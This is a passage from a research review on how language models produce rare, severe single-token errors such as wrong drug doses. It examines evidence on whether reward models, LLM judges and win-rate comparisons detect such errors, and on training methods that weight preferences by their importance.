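The good results of the larger models may not carry over to doses. A model can catch "40 − 7 = 89" by redoing the subtraction with the numbers in the text. If "Give 5 mg" is wrong, nothing in the text shows it, so the model would have to recall the correct dose, which it has just failed to do. If it then calculates the injection volume from the 5 mg, the volume will match the wrong dose and make it look more trustworthy.

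### Unlucky draws and near-certain errors

The overdose in the morphine example was an unlucky draw with a 2% probability, but a model can also give a wrong token a probability close to 100%. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how common each kind of error is, though only in mathematics and in seven small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one answer to each of 230 problems.

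The researchers then went through every answer token by token. At each position, they had the same model finish the answer 64 times from that point and used the share of correct results to estimate the probability of success. They call a token a cliff token if this probability drops sharply when the model writes it. In one answer, Llama 3.1 8B had to factor 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged, and most attempts to finish the answer from there failed.

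An estimate from 64 attempts is rough, so a small drop may be noise. If the estimates before and after the token are $p$ and $q$, the drop counts as a cliff only if

$$p - q > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{64}+\frac{q(1-q)}{64}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for a one-sided test at the 95% level. For example, a drop from 69% to 34% is 35 points, well above the required threshold of about 24.

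Ko and colleagues found 709 cliff tokens in 1,610 answers. Some are probably false alarms, because they applied the test at every token. If the true success probability stays at 50%, noise alone will pass the threshold once every few hundred tokens.

A second experiment with fresh samples is more convincing. Ko and colleagues took wrong answers that contained a cliff and restarted the model just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of school problems, using 21 answers, a single new attempt succeeded 60% of the time from before the token and 23% from after it (the paper's pass@1 measure). Most other settings showed the same pattern, but some had very few answers and small differences, such as 38% against 36% for Qwen3-4B, with four answers.

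With 64 new attempts from before the cliff, the models solved every problem at least once. This is unsurprising, because a token can be a cliff only if the estimated success probability before it was at least 18%, which makes 64 failures in a row unlikely.

A cliff doesn't always ruin the answer, and the token that triggers a failure may not be the visible mistake. Of the 358 answers with at least one cliff, 32% still ended correctly. In one of them, by Qwen3-4B, the success probability dropped at two tokens, but the miscalculated number, 443, appeared elsewhere. The probability recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself. Ko and colleagues do not report how often the trigger and the visible mistake differ. They probably coincide more often when the model states a dose outright, because there is no calculation in which an earlier token could have caused the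 error.

The researchers sorted the cliffs into three types:

- **Deterministic:** the token was the model's first choice, with a probability of roughly 99% or more.
- **Uncertain:** the token was the first choice, but other tokens had a real chance.
- **Sampled-off:** the token was not the first choice, and the random draw picked it anyway.

The exact boundary is an entropy of 0.0561, the lowest possible when the top token has a probability of 99%. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are.

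| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 36% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | 25% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45% | 30% | 21% |

Unlucky sampling causes some failures. Tokens other than the model's first choice made up less than 5% of everything the models wrote but 18% to 62% of the cliffs. When Ko and colleagues replaced the 17 such tokens at Qwen3-8B's cliffs with the model's first choice, the probability of success rose in all but two cases.

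Within both the Qwen and Llama families, larger models had a greater share of deterministic cliffs. If this continues in much larger models, most of their remaining errors will be ones that more cautious sampling can't prevent. But the difference between families was greater than the effect of size. The smallest Qwen model had a larger deterministic share than the largest Llama, so it is risky to extrapolate to today's leading models. These figures are shares of the cliffs, so they don't show that larger models make more deterministic errors overall.

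Related models tend to share these errors. Ko and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the text leading up to 46 deterministic cliffs from Qwen3-8B, and its first choice was the same bad token in 44 of them. When they tested Qwen3-8B on 37 cliffs from Qwen3-0.6B, it matched the bad token in all of them. Checking a model's answer with another model from the same family would therefore miss almost all of these errors.

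The last experiment tested whether training on single tokens could remove cliffs. At each cliff in a set of training problems, the researchers looked for better tokens among the model's ten most probable choices and paired each with the cliff token. They then applied DPO to that one position, a method they call Cliff-DPO. The developers of Phi-4 had earlier done much the same with what they called pivotal tokens.

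Training Llama 3.1 8B on uncertain cliffs, a method called Cliff-DPO, raised its accuracy on the GSM8K school math problems from 82.2% to 84.6%. Ordinary DPO reached 83.2% and updated nearly 2 million token positions, compared with about 21,000 for Cliff-DPO. cDPO, which weights the tokens in wrong answers by their estimated contribution to the failure, did about as well as Cliff-DPO on GSM8K and better on a similar test.

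Training on deterministic cliffs left Llama 3.1 8B at 82.1%. It changed the average probability of deterministic-cliff tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points in any of the three models tested, while training on uncertain cliffs lowered the average probability of uncertain-cliff tokens by up to 5 points. A token with a probability of 99.9% has a score about 7 points above all other tokens combined, so a small change in its score hardly affects its probability. However, when Ko and colleagues gave each type the same amount of training, deterministic cliffs produced the best results for Llama-3.2-1B on two of the three main tests.

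Finding the cliffs took about two and a half hours per answer on a high-end chip, and it requires a known correct result. The method also misses errors that were likely from the start. Llama-3.2-1B got all 30 problems from a hard mathematics competition wrong without a single cliff, because its success probability never reached 5%. A model that has learned a wrong dose would probably show no cliff at the wrong digit either, because nearly all 64 attempts would already fail from the first word of the answer.

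## Do judges and reward models notice the wrong word?

Judges and reward models usually notice a wrong number when they can compare it with the right one, but often miss it when they have to rely on their training. Early tests mostly gave them nothing to compare against, and many models did little better than guessing. In a 2026 test, LLM judges with access to patient records caught 93% of tenfold dose changes. But if such errors are rare, most of a judge's alarms will still be false.

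### Early tests

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and checked which answer got the higher score. In one pair, about the physics thought experiment Schrödinger's cat, the answers are identical except that the cat illustrates quantum superposition in the correct one and quantum entanglement in the wrong one.

The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this 0.01 gap gives the correct answer a 50.2% chance of being preferred. A third answer repeated the mistake but ended with an extra phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. That phrase raised the score by 0.19 to 4.66, which gives the third answer about a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

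To find out how often polish beats correctness, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per question, which fall into three groups:

- **Easy:** the correct answer has the richer style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
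- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the richer style.

One of the best reward models of the time got 46.6% of the Hard comparisons right, below the 50% expected from guessing. A leading model scored about 70% across all three groups.

Most of RM-Bench, however, doesn't test single words. Only 129 of its 1,327 questions are chat questions, for which GPT-4o planted factual errors in a correct answer. The math and code pairs are separate attempts at the same problem and may differ throughout, while the safety pairs mostly compare a refusal with a reply. Length also confounds the chat results, even when both answers are supposed to have the same style. The detailed wrong answers averaged 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a bias toward long answers would lower the Normal scores too.

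Another early test, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs* (2024), examined LLM judges instead of reward models. It used 2,400 answers with targeted errors in 22 categories, according to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026). On average, the judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. They did better with a reference answer than when they scored an answer alone or compared two answers.

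### Reward models in 2026

A reward model may score low on the Hard comparisons because it doesn't detect the error, or because it detects the error but gives more weight to length and formatting. An experiment in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) helps to separate these causes, although its aim was to reduce the bias toward style.

Researchers trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on a popular set of preference pairs and estimated how each pair affected its performance on the three RM-Bench difficulty groups. They then retrained it, giving more weight to pairs that helped with Hard comparisons and less to pairs that helped with Easy ones.

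| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 percentage points to 17, so the new model depended much less on style. But it did no better on Normal comparisons, where style doesn't help identify the right answer, and still preferred the wrong answer about three times in ten. Those mistakes look like failures to recognize the error, and correcting the bias toward style didn't reduce them.

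Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights, so the gain on Hard comparisons may be smaller elsewhere. On another benchmark, the model's score fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%. They trace the style bias to the preference data. In public datasets, the longer answer is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs, and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

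*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to list the differences between two answers before judging them. The model quotes the text that shows each difference and marks the difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting normally count as immaterial. The model then writes criteria based on the material differences, checks both answers against them and picks the better one. In training, it gets no reward for a wrong verdict, and its reward for a correct verdict is larger when its list matches more of the reference differences.

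| Model | RM-Bench, all questions | Chat questions only |
|---|---|---|
| RIGHTDIFF (8 billion parameters) | 76.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 72.5% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 61.0% | 62.5% |

RIGHTDIFF had the highest overall score of the 16 models tested, but it still preferred the wrong answer in more than a quarter of the chat comparisons. These results don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do, because the general-purpose judges tested all date from 2024. The tests also left out a family of reward models, trained on 26 million selected pairs, that Wang and colleagues describe as the state of the art in resisting style bias on RM-Bench.

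Listing differences should help with minimal pairs, where the error is the only difference, but it doesn't show which version is right. A reward model that correctly lists "0.5 mg" against "5 mg" as a material difference still can't reliably choose between them without information about the correct dose.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by having models pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The factuality part has 475 questions. Some of its wrong answers contain mistakes that models made on their own, and others come from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Among the top models, factuality scores ranged from 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 87.2% for a specialized judge built on Qwen 2.5. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%.

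These scores may be too high. Malik and colleagues labeled the answers by having two language models judge each one, keeping it only if the models agreed, with spot checks by people. A wrong answer was counted as accurate if both models missed the error, and dropped if only one noticed it. The errors that are hardest for language models to notice are therefore the least likely to be counted as errors in the test.

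### Planted errors in patient records

Farrow and colleagues, discussed earlier, had already found that LLM-based evaluation can miss errors in medical answers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested which errors judges miss and what information they need to catch them. The study looked at AI agents that use electronic health records to look up test results and order drugs, tests and referrals.

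The tasks came from MedAgentBench, which has 300 tasks written by doctors and a simulated record system with 100 patients. Only three of the tasks call for a drug order, so Ghafouri added 15 about replacing magnesium or potassium. Two open models attempted all the tasks. Ghafouri kept runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and wrote scripted runs where none was suitable. This gave 193 correct runs.

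Ghafouri then made 416 copies with exactly one error each, covering eight types of error. Another 60 copies had only harmless edits, such as an extra zero at the end of a decimal. Six open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, judged every run separately.

The main score compares each faulty run with its correct original:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their originals flagged}$$

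A judge that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. A perfect judge scores 1. Ghafouri also varied how much the judges could see, with these results when the instructions told them to check each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ if the fault left the final answer unchanged | Δ if it changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
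| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data from the patient's record | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. With a more general instruction, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Some of this failure was unavoidable. An agent can order ten times the right dose and still end with the same message as in the correct run, so the judge reads the same text for both. But the judges did no better when the fault changed the final answer, because they had nothing to check the answer against.

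An ordinary detection rate would have hidden this problem. None of the 12 most dangerous faults changed the final answer, yet under the general instruction, the judges who saw only that answer flagged 89% of them. They were flagging text identical to that of a correct run.

The judges did well on most types of fault when given the full record and the agent's reasoning. The table shows the six judges' average next to the rule-based checker's result.

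| Fault | Faulty runs | Caught by judges | Caught by checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit swapped, number unchanged | 60 | 99% | 30% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 0% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 95% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% |
| Missing order reported as done | 60 | 80% | 100% |
| Order decision contradicts the lab result | 60 | 78% | 100% |
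| Value from the record misreported | 60 | 49% | 70% |

The judges caught at least 93% of each of four error types that are close to single-token failures: swapped units, wrong patient numbers, wrong codes and wrong doses. But they missed half of the misreported values, which can also be a single wrong number.

In some of the misses, the judge detected the error but gave it no weight. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 runs that judges had marked as safe, and in nine of them the judge had pointed out that the reported value contradicted the record. Better error detection would not have prevented these misses.

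Adding the agent's reasoning made the results worse, lowering Δ for misreported values by 0.18, to 0.45. This may be because the reasoning repeats the wrong value and builds an argument around it. The safest evidence for a judge may be the raw data without the agent's account.

The dose result is based on only 18 faulty runs, nine of them with tenfold overdoses. MedGemma 27B, a medically tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, missed four of the nine. The other five judges, including the ordinary Gemma 3, caught all nine. Nine cases from one model are too few to show that medical training makes judges worse, but they are a good reason to test a medical judge on doses before trusting it. The runs were also tidier than real ones, since Ghafouri had scripted 32 of the 34 correct runs that included a drug order.

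The judges also did surprisingly well on skipped lab checks, an error of omission. MedAgentBench's own grader accepted all 38 runs with skipped checks. Ghafouri cites another 2026 study in which judges of AI-written clinical notes could detect added or altered text but were near chance on omissions. A missing step may be easier to find in an agent's run than a missing sentence in a note because the run includes a list of the agent's actions.

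A majority vote of the six judges caught 87% of the faults, and the checker caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, because they missed different faults. For example, the checker had no rule for wrong codes, but the judges caught almost all of them. The checker could not raise a false alarm in this test, because Ghafouri had used it to select the correct runs. It might raise them in real use, which matters when combining it with the judges.

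All the faults were planted one at a time, in short tasks on one simulated system. Errors that agents make by themselves may be harder to catch, especially if one mistake leads to others that are consistent with it.

### How many alarms are real?

About two thirds of the runs in the main comparison were faulty. A hospital would hope for far fewer, and the share of a judge's alarms that are real depends heavily on how common faults are. If a share $p$ of runs is faulty, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the faulty runs and a share $f$ of the correct ones, then

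$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Gemma 3 27B, one of the two strongest judges, caught 85% of the faults and flagged 3% of the correct runs. The 3% is a rounded figure. Five false alarms in the 193 correct runs, or 2.6%, would reproduce the results that Ghafouri gives for the strongest judge when 5% or 1% of runs are faulty. The same rates also show what would happen at one in 1,000:

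| Share of runs with a fault | Faulty runs in 10,000 | Faults caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 425 | 246 | 63% |
| 1% | 100 | 85 | 256 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 or 9 | 259 | 3% |

When 1% of runs are faulty, three out of four alarms are false even though the judge passes 97% of correct runs, because there are 99 correct runs for every faulty one. When one run in 1,000 is faulty, a person would have to check about 30 alarms to find one real fault.

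Whether this is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer who reads the 341 flagged runs instead of all 10,000 would find 85 of the 100 faults, but a system that automatically blocks every flagged order would stop three correct orders for each faulty one.

The estimate is also rough because it rests on only five false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. At a fault rate of 1%, between an eighth and nearly half of alarms could be real.

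A judge with a lower Δ can be the better choice when faults are rare. The smaller gpt-oss model (20 billion parameters) had the second-lowest Δ of the six because it caught only 71% of faults, but it flagged only about 1% of correct runs. If one run in 100 is faulty, about 40% of its alarms would be real, compared with 25% for Gemma 3. It would also miss 29 of every 100 faults, while Gemma 3 would miss 15, so a hospital would have to decide whether false alarms or missed faults are worse.

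### When the right number is in view

Seeing the correct number doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, gave models real claims from fact-checking sites together with evidence, and asked whether each claim was true. They then altered the numbers in true claims so that the evidence contradicted them. They tested ten models but left two weak ones out of the main results. Three of the other eight ran both with and without a reasoning mode. Without any examples in the prompt, the eight models rejected these shares of the altered claims:

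| Change to the claim | Example | Altered claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random number of the same length | 100,000 becomes 423,823 | 79–97% |
| Number raised by 10% and spelled out | 100 becomes "one hundred and ten" | 56–86% |
| Minus sign added | 4% becomes −4% | 25–63% |

A minus sign reverses the meaning of a percentage, but the models often treated it as a typing error or a stray hyphen. A judge's job is to find such errors, so it should not read past them as one would in a friend's message.

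There is little evidence that OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5 detected the added minus signs, because both models also rejected many true claims. o3 rejected 25% of the claims with an added minus sign and 24% of the true claims that Aarnes and Setty had left unchanged. For GPT-5, the figures were 33% and 24%. These figures are imprecise because only 51 claims had an added minus sign.

With examples of altered claims in the prompt, the models rejected many more altered claims, but also more true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode rejected 88% of the claims with a minus sign, up from 59%, and 37% of the unaltered true claims, up from 28%. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode rejected 74% of the claims with a minus sign, up from 34%, and 29% of the true claims, up from 14%.

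How strict a judge should be about a wrong number depends on what the number is for. In one case, a model accepted a claim of $330,000 when the figure in the evidence was $300,000, treating the gap as a minor discrepancy. That is defensible for a sum in a news story. But a 10% difference in a drug dose may matter, depending on the drug, and a 10% difference in a patient's record number would point to the wrong patient.

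Judges make similar mistakes with units. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) used language models to grade answers to school math problems against an answer key. They checked 100 gradings by hand for each of three judges, and every mistake they found involved units. Gemma 2 27B wrongly accepted answers at a rate of 15%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at a rate of 4%. GPT-4o never accepted a wrong answer but rejected correct ones at a rate of 10%.

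The grading instructions, under which "10" and "$10" are equivalent, may have contributed. That rule is reasonable when a question asks for a price, but a judge that applies it too broadly will ignore units. GPT-4o, by contrast, was too strict about them. These models date from 2024. In Ghafouri's test, newer judges caught 99% of swapped units, though the units there were part of a drug order or a recorded measurement.

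How a judge compares an answer with the evidence also matters. Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, and their reference answers, and produced five versions of each answer, each with more errors than the last. In one example, the first faulty version changes only the date of the Declaration of Independence, from July 4 to August 5, 1776. A good scorer should give each version a lower mark than the one before.

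The researchers compared two methods, both with access to the reference answer. An LLM judge reads the whole answer and gives it a score. Claim-by-claim checking splits the answer and the reference into separate statements, then tests whether the answer's statements and the reference's support each other. The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how well each method ranked the versions. Here, tau is −1 if every pair of versions is in the right order and 0 if the order is random.

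| Model | Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | LLM judge | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LLM judge | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a small comparison model | Claim by claim | −0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | Claim by claim | −0.95 |

The two results for Llama 3.3 70B make the fairest comparison. If no scores are tied, a tau of −0.86 means that 93% of pairs are in the right order, and −0.94 means 97%. So the share of pairs in the wrong order fell by more than half when Llama only split up the text and a small specialized model did the comparing. Splitting probably helps because a wrong date is a small part of a paragraph but the main claim of a sentence such as "Congress adopted the Declaration on August 5."

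Gharsallah and colleagues ran these experiments in 2025 on models that are now old, and they did not test models that reason at length before giving a score. They also measured whether scores fell as the number of errors increased, so their results don't give a detection rate for a single wrong word.

### Human raters

There is much less evidence about whether people notice these errors when they compare polished answers. Gharsallah and colleagues asked two evaluators whether errors planted by their software or by a human expert better matched the intended level of wrongness. The evaluators gave the same verdict on 41 of 80 pairs, only slightly more than expected by chance given how often each evaluator chose each verdict. But they were judging the quality of known errors, so the result doesn't show how well people find hidden ones.

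A study called *TRUE* (2022), which Gharsallah and colleagues also describe, comes closer. It re-examined 80 examples that its three best automatic checkers had all apparently got wrong, and found that the human label was mistaken in 35 of them. These cases were unusually difficult, so the share can't be generalized to all human labels, but some apparent failures by automatic judges are really errors in the human labels.

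Raters who compare chatbot answers for preference data probably have a harder task than doctors who check AI scribes' notes, because the raters have no consultation to remember and may not have a dosing guide or any medical training.

### Evidence matters more than the size of the error

The size of an error doesn't reliably predict whether a judge will catch it. In Ghafouri's test, judges who saw only the final answer could not detect tenfold dose changes, while judges who saw the order and the patient's record caught 93% of the same changes. In *NumPert*, the models always saw the evidence, and their results depended on whether they treated the altered number as important.

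A judge comparing the two morphine answers side by side can easily find the difference between 0.5 mg and 5 mg, but nothing in the answers shows which dose is right. If the judge doesn't know, its choice is close to random because the answers are otherwise identical, and the preference label is about as likely to favor the overdose as the correct dose. A dosing guide and the baby's weight would probably help such a judge more than being better at spotting small differences.

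## Do win rates hide rare severe errors?

Win rates hide rare severe errors even when the judge notices every error, because a model loses one comparison whether its answer is dangerous or just dull. Most tests are also too small to contain many dangerous answers. Weighting errors by severity fixes the equal counting but not the small sample, and which model comes out ahead can depend on the weights chosen.

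### How often a rare error shows up

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 answers, and a developer compares it with a rival on 500 prompts. The chance that at least one of the 500 answers contains such an error is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{500}\approx 39\%$$

In about six tests out of ten, the error would not appear at all, so even a perfect judge could not catch it. If the error appears once and turns a win into a loss, the win rate falls by 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points. It falls by 0.1 points if the comparison would otherwise have been a tie, and not at all if the model would have lost anyway.

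If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the win rate falls by at most 0.1 points on average, much less than it varies by chance. A win rate near 50% on 500 prompts has a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, and a developer would need almost a million prompts to reduce that margin to 0.1 points. Yet a chatbot with this error rate that answered a million questions a day would give 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

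A test that finds no errors isn't very reassuring either. After $n$ answers without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the 95% confidence level. For 500 answers, that is 0.6%, or one in 167.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 500 answers | Clean answers needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | about 3,000 |
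| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | about 30,000 |

Testers can partly solve this by choosing their questions. If 5% of users' questions are about doses and all the dangerous errors occur there, a rate of one in 1,000 overall is a rate of one in 50 on dose questions. A test of 500 dose questions would then find about 10 errors. This works only for kinds of error the testers anticipated. Reviewing a sample of ordinary answers can catch other kinds, but it can't systematically find severe but rare failures, as Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues argue in *First, do NOHARM* (2025).

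Win rates are more likely to reveal common errors. If 5% of answers contained a serious error, as roughly 5% of notes did in the Davis scribe pilot, the win rate could fall by up to 5 points, which is just above the margin of error on 500 prompts.

### Why counting wins can pick the wrong model

A bigger test would contain more dangerous answers, but each would still count as one loss. Whitfill and Slocum (*Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, 2025) argue that counting this way makes it impossible to choose reliably between models. In their example, model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, while model B gives slightly better answers on two others. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical fix is worth 100 points and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, model A leads 100 to 0.4.

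Their main theorem concerns ordinal data, meaning labels that record which of two answers is better but not by how much. It holds that no training method using only such labels can always find the model that the developer would most prefer. The proof constructs two developers who give identical labels but want different models. With the morphine question, it goes like this:

1. Two available models differ on only two prompts. The first gives the right morphine dose but writes a clumsy birthday poem. The second gives the overdose but writes a charming poem.
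2. A hospital and a greeting-card company both prefer the right dose and the charming poem, so their labels are the same.
3. The hospital wants the first model, and the greeting-card company wants the second.
4. The training method receives the same data from both, so it must choose the same model for both. One of them gets the wrong model.

More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two sets would still match. Win rates have the same problem, since each model wins one of the two comparisons and they tie at 50%.

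The theorem applies only when there is a trade-off between models. If one available model were at least as good as the others on every prompt, comparisons alone could identify it. The theorem also rules out only a method that always works, so a method may fail for some conceivable developer and still work well for most real ones. A hospital could give dose questions more weight, but that would add information about importance that the comparisons don't contain. Whitfill and Slocum recommend adding such information in another form.

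There is some evidence that training makes such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it started. Training had improved the fit on some prompts at the expense of others, with no information about which ones mattered. A higher loss on a pair doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes a worse answer, so this is only indirect evidence of harm.

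Reward models don't solve the problem, even though they turn comparisons into numerical scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between two answers depends on how often raters choose one over the other. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and 99% prefer the correct dose to the overdose. Both gaps are $\ln 99$, or about 4.6 points. The gap measures how sure people are that one answer is better, and they can be very sure even when the difference is trivial. Most datasets also have only one comparison per pair, so they don't show how often raters would choose each answer.

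Whitfill and Slocum also make a less convincing statistical objection. When they asked people to put a value on the difference between two answers, the values did not follow the bell-like logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. But that curve describes random variation in repeated choices between the same two answers, not how values vary across thousands of different pairs.

### Asking raters for a price

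To measure how much each improvement matters, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to choose the better of two chatbot answers and state the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. Some raters instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, and raters reported that naming a price made each one take only about 6–10% longer.

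They then changed DPO to use the prices, in a method they call cardinal DPO. Ordinary DPO has no target for how strongly the model should favor the better answer. Cardinal DPO trains the gap between the two answers' scores to match the price $w$ by minimizing

$$\big(r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse}) - w\big)^2$$

where $r$ is DPO's built-in score for an answer, based on how much more likely training has made it. A cheap improvement needs only a small gap, and an expensive one needs a large gap.

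The prices are an unreliable measure of harm. Only five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, set them, and each training pair had a price from just one of them. On a small shared set, the raters agreed about 67% of the time. They paid no real money, but Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. Whitfill and Slocum also rescale each rater's prices, so a rater who names higher prices across the board doesn't distort the results. A bigger concern is that raters were asked what a better answer was worth to them, but an overdose would harm someone else.

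The data may also contain few dangerous errors. In one randomly chosen example of a large penalty, one answer listed common data structures and the other was useless but not harmful, containing only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. If one in 1,000 answers has a dangerous error, 25,000 pairs would contain about 50 such answers.

The most direct test of the idea used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for raters to choose between whole models as well as individual answers. Cardinal DPO picked the model that the rater preferred, or one the rater liked equally, in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. So prices contain useful information about which model people want. But comparisons alone usually led to the right model too, probably because the model that wins more prompts is often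 the better one.

A second experiment used a reward model instead of human raters to supply the exact difference in value between two answers. Cardinal DPO's average score was 50% higher than DPO's, and most of its advantage came from pairs with a large difference in value. This result shows what can be achieved with exact values, but the values human raters give are much noisier.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human prices. The first four rows show how often each method ranked a pair of answers in the same order as the rater:

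| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better on expensive and substantive differences and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both methods ranked fewer than half of the substantive pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The results also depended heavily on a setting that limits how far training can move the model. Across three of its values, cardinal DPO's score on all pairs ranged from 34% to 65%. Scores on tests of knowledge and truthfulness hardly changed.

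None of these experiments counted dangerous errors, so they don't show that prices make overdoses rarer. The Arena-Hard result is itself a win rate, which by Whitfill and Slocum's argument can't show whether the extra wins were on prompts that mattered.

### Graded labels

A cheaper option is to keep the grades that many raters already give, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", instead of discarding them before training. Llama 2's developers required a larger score gap for stronger preferences, and others multiplied the training loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the grade, but these numbers were fixed. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns them from the data. The method uses cut-offs to divide the range of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and training adjusts the scores and the cut-offs together.

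On a standard benchmark, their reward model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The average gap in favor of the wrong answer also fell by 87%, from 3.83 points to 0.50, and the largest fell from about 20 points to less than 2.5. This is useful because a language model trained on the scores will learn most from large gaps. However, the method penalizes large cut-offs, which tends to keep all the scores small, so part of the 87% drop may reflect a change of scale.

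The new method had a smaller advantage over earlier ways of using grades. Its best version had the highest average in seven of 12 comparisons across two benchmarks, three base models and two datasets. It was better than the older methods at predicting the grades themselves. On new pairs with seven possible grades, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. The older methods' best results were 16% and 49%, after the researchers fitted cut-offs to those methods' scores.

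Grades show roughly how much better one answer is than another, but only up to the highest grade. Raters have to use "significantly better" both for a complete answer over "#NAME?" and for a safe dose over a fatal one. With loss weights of 1, 2 and 3, a fatal overdose counts as much as three slight preferences about wording, and a rater can't indicate that it is a thousand times worse.

### When people care about different things

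Whitfill and Slocum's problem concerns trade-offs between prompts, so it arises even with a single rater. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of information between people on a single prompt. The survey applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. A common goal in the field is to maximize welfare, the average benefit to everyone affected.

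Suppose an answer wrongly says that isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, is safe in pregnancy, but has a better layout than a correct answer. Of 100 users, 60 can't become pregnant and gain 0.1 points each from the better layout, while the other 40 lose 1 point each because of the error. The wrong answer wins 60% of comparisons, but choosing it results in a net loss of 34 points (6 − 40). Now suppose 60 people prefer one cookie recipe by half a point and 40 prefer another by half a point. The first recipe also wins 60% of comparisons, but choosing it results in a net gain of 10 points (30 − 20). Both winners have the same win rate, but only the recipe is a better choice than its alternative.

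Halpern and colleagues show that this is a general problem. Even with only two answers, win rates can't reliably identify the one with the higher welfare unless the chance of choosing an answer rises in a straight line with its benefit. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't meet this condition because its curve is S-shaped.

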